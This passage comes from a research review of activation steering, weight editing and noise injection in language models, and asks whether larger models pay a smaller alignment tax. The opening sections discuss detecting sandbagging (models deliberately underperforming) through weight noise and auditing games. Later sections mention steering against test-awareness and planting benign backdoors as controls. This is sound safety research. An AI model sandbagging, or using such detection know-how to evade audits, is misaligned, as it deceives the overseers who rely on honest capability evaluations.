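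In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added untargeted random noise to the weights of models instructed or trained to underperform. This could raise the models' scores considerably, whereas ordinary models tended to get worse with noise. Sandbagging probably relies on a more delicate mechanism than the skill it hides, so moderate noise would disrupt the sandbagging first.

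They summarised the effect with an improvement ratio:

ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

Taking the highest of several scores exaggerates the effect. If ten noisy versions of a model each had a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors on a test of 100 questions were independent, the best would score about 58% on average. The ratio would be about 1.15 even though the noise had not helped.

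A later test of adding noise was less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute ran games in which one team tried to catch sandbagging models that another team had prepared. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that, after the main game, researchers used small adapters to add noise to these models' weights. Scores sometimes rose, by a factor of up to 1.25 for one model on two difficult benchmarks, but the method was unreliable. A higher score after adding noise shows that the model could do better, but not whether it was holding back deliberately or underperforming for an innocent reason, such as a test that fails to bring out a skill the model has.

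### What kept the damage low

Most of the successful methods protected ordinary text by limiting how much of it the edit could affect. The mirror rule barely moved tokens near the boundary, and concept ablation was no longer active when the finished model ran. These results support the view that much of the damage to normal performance comes from poorly targeted edits. The gains from projecting out the shared mean also support it, as do the less consistent gains from cost-aware steering.

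The comparison on MASK is the best evidence, because the fixed push and the mirror rule used the same direction and restored almost the same amount of honesty. The fixed push lowered the MMLU score by 13 points, and about 10 of those points were therefore avoidable. The improvement came from choosing which tokens to move and how far, so targeting a behaviour precisely takes more than an accurate direction.

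A rule that spares ordinary text can still damage text that needs correcting. When Llama was instructed to be dishonest, its answers scored 94 for coherence without steering and between 87 and 89 with any of the three rules. The mirror rule preserved coherence no better than the fixed push, even though it restored less honesty. Under compassion steering, however, the mirror rule raised coherence from 88 to 95. The loss under honesty steering could come from mechanisms that honesty shares with fluent writing, or from steering too strongly.

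Edits made during training are also limited evidence about what edits can do afterwards, because the rest of the network can adapt to an edit during training. In the persona-subspace study, deleting the same directions worked far less well after fine-tuning than during it.

The noise experiments suggest another reason why a behaviour may disappear before normal performance suffers. Random noise isn't targeted at any behaviour, yet it sometimes disrupted sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying skill. Which fails first therefore also depends on how fragile the behaviour is compared with the abilities around it, and choosing a better direction cannot change that relative fragility.

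## Whether larger models pay less

The claim that larger models have a smaller alignment tax may mean that alignment training reduces their capabilities less, that a weaker edit can suppress a behaviour in them, or that they can withstand a stronger edit. An edit has a usable range only if its suppression threshold is below its damage threshold, so both must be measured. Suppose that an edit has a suppression threshold of 0.7 and a damage threshold of 1.0 in a small model, and thresholds of 1.4 and 1.2 in a larger one. The larger model withstands a stronger edit but has no usable range, because any edit strong enough to suppress the behaviour also damages normal performance. Most studies of model size measure at most one of these thresholds.

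### The cost of alignment training

The best-known evidence that larger models lose less performance comes from training. Canale's review of October 2026 reports that RLHF reduced the capability of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but gave models with 13 and 52 billion an "alignment bonus" on tests without worked examples. Prompting also reduced performance more in small models. Askell and colleagues, whose models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, suggested that their 4,600-word prompt confused the small ones.

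Neither result is much evidence about targeted edits. RLHF rewards useful answers over many steps of training, so it can bring out skills while it suppresses unwanted behaviour. A large model may have more skill to bring out, and the resulting gain can hide a loss. Deleting a direction teaches the model nothing, so it can raise a score only if that direction was interfering with performance. A small model's trouble with a long prompt is even less relevant, because an edit doesn't add any text for the model to read.

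The comparisons also need a common target. If training changes the behaviour of a large model less than that of a small one, the large model may lose less capability for that reason alone. Canale found no earlier study that directly measured, across sizes, what it takes to bring a model to a fixed safety target. He ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted the compute needed for each target as

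compute needed = a·N^α

where N is the number of parameters. For false answers α was −0.05, so the compute hardly changed with size. For risky stated dispositions it was 0.48, which means that a model 144 times larger needed about 11 times the compute. The estimate for sycophancy, 0.89, was too uncertain to interpret. These figures measure the effort of training and not the capability it costs, so they do not show whether the tax shrinks.

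### The strength needed to suppress a behaviour

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering had less effect in larger models. They used Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, added a difference-in-means vector at one layer at a time, and recorded how far it changed the models' choices between two written answers. To the largest effect at each size they fitted

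peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three steadily falling points, so a good fit is no evidence that the decline really has this shape.

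Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. That is plausible, but the vectors may also have been weaker relative to the activations in larger models, because the researchers scaled each one to the average length of their steering vectors rather than to the length of the activations. They did not measure capability, and they suggest testing stronger vectors while monitoring it as a next step.

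The choice of units can reverse the trend. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. They measured how much more likely the concept's words became relative to those of a control such as Tokyo. When they used a fixed layer, a raw coefficient and a simpler measure of success, the effect grew with size across the Qwen3 models. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' length, with no clear relation to model size.

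Wu and colleagues then set the push as a fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖u

Wu and colleagues also chose the layer and strength for each model on one set of concepts and tested them on another. Steering now had a significant effect at every size. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose by an estimated 0.31 per doubling in size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). Over the whole range, the interval runs from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 3.3. For comparison, the effects in four of the five models between 24 and 72 billion parameters were between 4.5 and 7.1. A steep decline is therefore unlikely, at least up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models came from several families, and they conclude only that steering still worked in those models.

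This is good evidence that steering still works at 72 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how the suppression threshold changes with model size. Each model ran at its own best setting, so a larger model might need a larger c to produce the same effect. Making a model mention Paris is also a different task from removing a behaviour. The same caution applies to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which tested Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 and the average effect more than tripled, though both levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters.

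### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A large model can sometimes recover from steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards features unrelated to the user's question. Llama-3.3-70B once answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again on the right subject. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

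McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature until the first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, which makes the comparison fairer than a shared coefficient would. Even so, they say they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the others. An earlier edit leaves more layers in which the model can correct the disturbance, and they chose the 70B model's layer partly because it made the recoveries easier to interpret.

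The model seems to restart largely in response to its own earlier text, and steering hindered recovery without preventing it. An unsteered copy of the 70B model, given the beginning of an off-topic answer, restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. The unsteered copy's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model's.

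If a suppressed behaviour could return in the same way, the suppression threshold would be higher for long answers than for short ones, and a test of only the opening sentence would miss the difference. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this. Their models returned to the user's question, whereas a model steered away from sycophancy may write nothing that looks like a mistake. A recovery rate of 3.8% could also make a target of 1% unreachable, but it might hardly affect a target of 10%.

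### The strength a model can withstand

Studies disagree about how much steering a model can withstand. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the largest steering coefficient at which a grader still judged the text coherent was generally lower in smaller models. But the same raw coefficient may represent a different relative push at each model size, so this may be another effect of the units.

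*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined score for steering success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 combinations of dataset and method, and the larger one in only 2. The score comes closer to measuring the usable range because it includes both the intended effect and the damage. But the comparison covers only two model sizes, and the combined score can't be used to tell whether the threshold for the intended effect or the threshold for damage moved.

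In the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues on adding styles to Llama models, the 8B model lost 46% of its MMLU accuracy above chance and the 70B model lost 20%, with similar gains in style. Incoherent answers were more likely to be wrong at both sizes, and the correlations between coherence and accuracy were almost identical (0.302 and 0.307). The larger model therefore probably lost less because its text stayed more coherent, rather than because it could reason better through incoherent text. However, the tool chose the settings for each model separately, so the 70B model may have lost less because it received a weaker edit.

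Differences between model families can easily hide an effect of size. Liu found that steering single neurons caused collapse at a strength of about 1.5 in Qwen and Llama models but 0.31 in Gemma, on a scale that adjusts for activation magnitude. Even within Gemma-2, larger size did not reliably protect against collapse, since the refusal edit that made the 9B model collapse rarely did so in the 2B model.

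### Sparing factual judgement

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads that signal that a statement is wrong. In each of twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the same heads were active when the model judged a false claim and when a user pressed it to agree with one. Zeroing 13 of these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. Zeroing such heads in Qwen2.5-32B also barely changed accuracy, which went from 68.5% to 67.5%.

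The edit made Gemma-2-2B more sycophantic, so the experiment shows that resistance to users can be separated from factual judgement, but it doesn't show that sycophancy can be removed with little damage. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Factual accuracy was 50% before and after, but that is what guessing would score on true-or-false questions, so the model had no accuracy above chance to lose. Pandey did not measure perplexity or KL divergence on neutral text at any model size. The results therefore give no damage threshold, and three accuracy figures for one skill are too few to establish a trend.

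### Repeated knowledge edits

Research on correcting facts tests more directly whether size protects a model from accumulated edits. Here the strength is the number of facts changed. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. With ROME, a method that rewrites part of one MLP matrix for each fact, performance fell more slowly in larger models. With MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, the damage did not depend on size. The paper's headline finding that larger models suffer fewer side effects therefore holds for ROME but not for MEMIT.

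The benefit of size may also depend on the skill being tested. Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) applied ROME to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Navigating the Dual Facets*. The larger model kept more of its ability to write code and answer questions in several languages, but both models declined similarly on MMLU and commonsense questions. The 7B model's MMLU score was 46.6% after 10 edits, 34.3% after 20 and 25.5% after 100, which is close to guessing. After 20 edits, it recalled only about half of the new facts, so the edits had begun to fail as well as damage the model.

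Lin and colleagues conjecture that the edited facts lie close to the knowledge MMLU tests, and that larger models keep both further from coding and languages. If so, greater size would protect distant skills but do little for those nearest the target. These nearest skills are often the ones at risk when the edit removes a behaviour. For example, removing sycophancy may make a model less likely to agree with true statements.

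The damage also depends on how the edits add up. To explain why general abilities decline as edits accumulate, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, track the condition number of the edited matrix:

condition number = largest singular value / smallest singular value

Repeated edits add up along some of the same directions, which increases the largest singular value and leaves the smallest almost unchanged. This raises the condition number, and with it the upper limit on how far an edit can disturb unrelated facts. When Ma and colleagues shrank the largest singular values of the accumulated update, the models kept more of their general ability and nearly all of the new facts. Some of the damage was therefore avoidable without a larger model.

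Like a raw steering coefficient, an edit count isn't scaled to the size of the model, so twenty edits may alter a large matrix proportionally less than a small one. These studies also edited many separate facts, whereas behavioural edits usually repeat or strengthen one change.

### More room and more redundancy

The main argument that removing a behaviour does less damage in larger models is that they have more room to represent things separately. Two random directions in a d-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about 1/√d. Activations have 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B, so the typical cosine falls from 0.016 to 0.011. This is a modest improvement for nearly nine times as many parameters, and the larger model probably represents more features too. If n features point in random directions, their squared overlaps with any one direction sum to about n/d,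 so interference falls only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

The most harmful overlaps aren't random either, and extra dimensions don't remove an overlap that training created. The overlap between the refusal direction and the shared mean, which predicted how much ablation changed ordinary answers, was larger in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B, but smaller in the 8B Llama model than in the 3B one.

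Some evidence suggests that larger models represent a behaviour more cleanly. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction linked to giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared cases in which the same model kept its answer to a question with cases in which it reversed its answer to the same question, to avoid confusing the question's difficulty with a tendency to give in.

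They scored each direction by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a reversal above a held answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Before collecting data they had set 0.70 as the minimum for a usable direction. No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer reached it, while all three larger models did. They then ablated the direction in three models:

| Model | AUROC | Change in reversals, in percentage points (95% interval) |
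|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, reversals fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction has to be well above the minimum before ablating it changes the behaviour. Three models are too few to confirm this, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap widely. The 14B model's direction was weaker than the 7B model's, with an AUROC of 0.720, and the researchers postponed ablating it to save money. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the direction becomes usable somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but not that it keeps getting easier to remove as models grow.

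The experiment also provides little evidence about damage, because it counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This makes the comparison of reversals fair, but it excludes every question that the ablation made the model get wrong.

A counterargument is that larger models have more redundancy. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 attention heads, five times as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and more layers in which other components can make up for an edit. Pandey found signs of this. Replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages had a clear effect in Mistral-7B, but in Llama-3.1-70B it had no more effect than doing the same to random heads. Ablating the sycophancy direction throughout the residual stream still affected the 70B model, again increasing its sycophancy, by 10.5 percentage points. Redundancy may therefore raise the suppression threshold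 much more for removing heads than for directional ablation, which deletes a signal regardless of which head wrote it.

Redundancy can protect ordinary skills as well. If it doubled both thresholds, the usable range would double, and the target behaviour would still disappear before normal performance dropped. Damage would come first only if redundancy protected the target behaviour more than it protected normal performance. Nobody has compared these two effects across model sizes.

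### An experiment that would decide

An experiment to settle the question would apply one kind of edit to one behaviour in a single family of models and measure both thresholds at every size. Qwen2.5 would be a reasonable choice, with seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, the models in such a family are trained separately, as Wu and colleagues point out about Qwen3, so even a clear trend might partly reflect differences in training.

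Comparisons between model sizes should use a behaviour that starts at the same rate in every model. In Aamir and Bin Adil's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B reversed 31% of its correct answers after an objection, and the 14B model reversed 15%. Reducing the rate to 5% would take a shift in log-odds of 2.1 in the smaller model and 1.2 in the larger. The larger model would therefore look easier to edit even if each unit of edit strength had the same effect in both. Researchers could avoid this by training a harmless backdoor into every model until it fired equally often in all of them. A planted behaviour may be shallower than one that arises in ordinary training, so they should also test a natural behaviour and define suppression as a fixed shift in log-odds.

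For strength, a common unit is the average share of an activation's length that the edit changes:

relative strength = average of ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

This works for both additive steering and directional ablation. The researchers should choose the layer by the same search in every model, edit the same fraction of the layers, and run every model at the same numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that lower precision changed about one in ten of their labels, although Wu and colleagues saw little difference when they compressed a 32B model.

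A five-point drop on MMLU is more serious for a model that scores 30% than for one that scores 85%. The largest acceptable drop on a benchmark should therefore be a share of the model's accuracy above chance, and there should also be a limit on the rise in loss on benign text.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses a simpler version of this approach. For each model, the researchers tried a range of strengths and kept the strongest that passed two tests. At least 75% of the steered text had to be coherent, and the text had to show the intended shift when the model read it again without steering. If the text never showed the shift, they used the strongest setting that passed the coherence test. Recording the strengths at which each test began to pass or fail would have given estimates of both thresholds.

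The result would be one number for each model:

R = damage threshold / suppression threshold

The usable range exists when R is above 1, and removing a behaviour does less damage to normal performance in larger models if R rises with size. If R varied randomly by about 30% between models, an experiment on seven model sizes could reliably detect a trend only if R changed by a factor of at least about 2.5 between the smallest and the largest. Repeating the experiment with several behaviours and a second model family would help more than adding prompts, because much of the variation would come from differences between models.

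A trend in small models might not continue in larger ones. Canale proved this for training effort that is a sum of parts growing at different rates. For example, if the effort is N^0.5 + 0.01·N^1.5, it grows roughly as the square root of N near N = 1, but in proportion to N near N = 100, where the two parts are equal. The suppression threshold could behave similarly if a form of redundancy that hardly matters in small models became important in large ones.

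Outside researchers cannot run the deciding experiment on models whose weights are private, so for the most capable models, only the laboratories and people they give access to can run it. According to the news site gentic.news, a team from the UK's AI Security Institute repeated a steering method from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. The team steered at all layers at once and tracked scores on MATH and on BFCL, a test of calling tools, to check that steering did not badly damage the model. Control vectors sometimes changed behaviour as much as vectors designed to affect the model's awareness of being tested. The deciding experiment would therefore need several control vectors at every model size, because a general disturbance could otherwise be mistaken for suppression.
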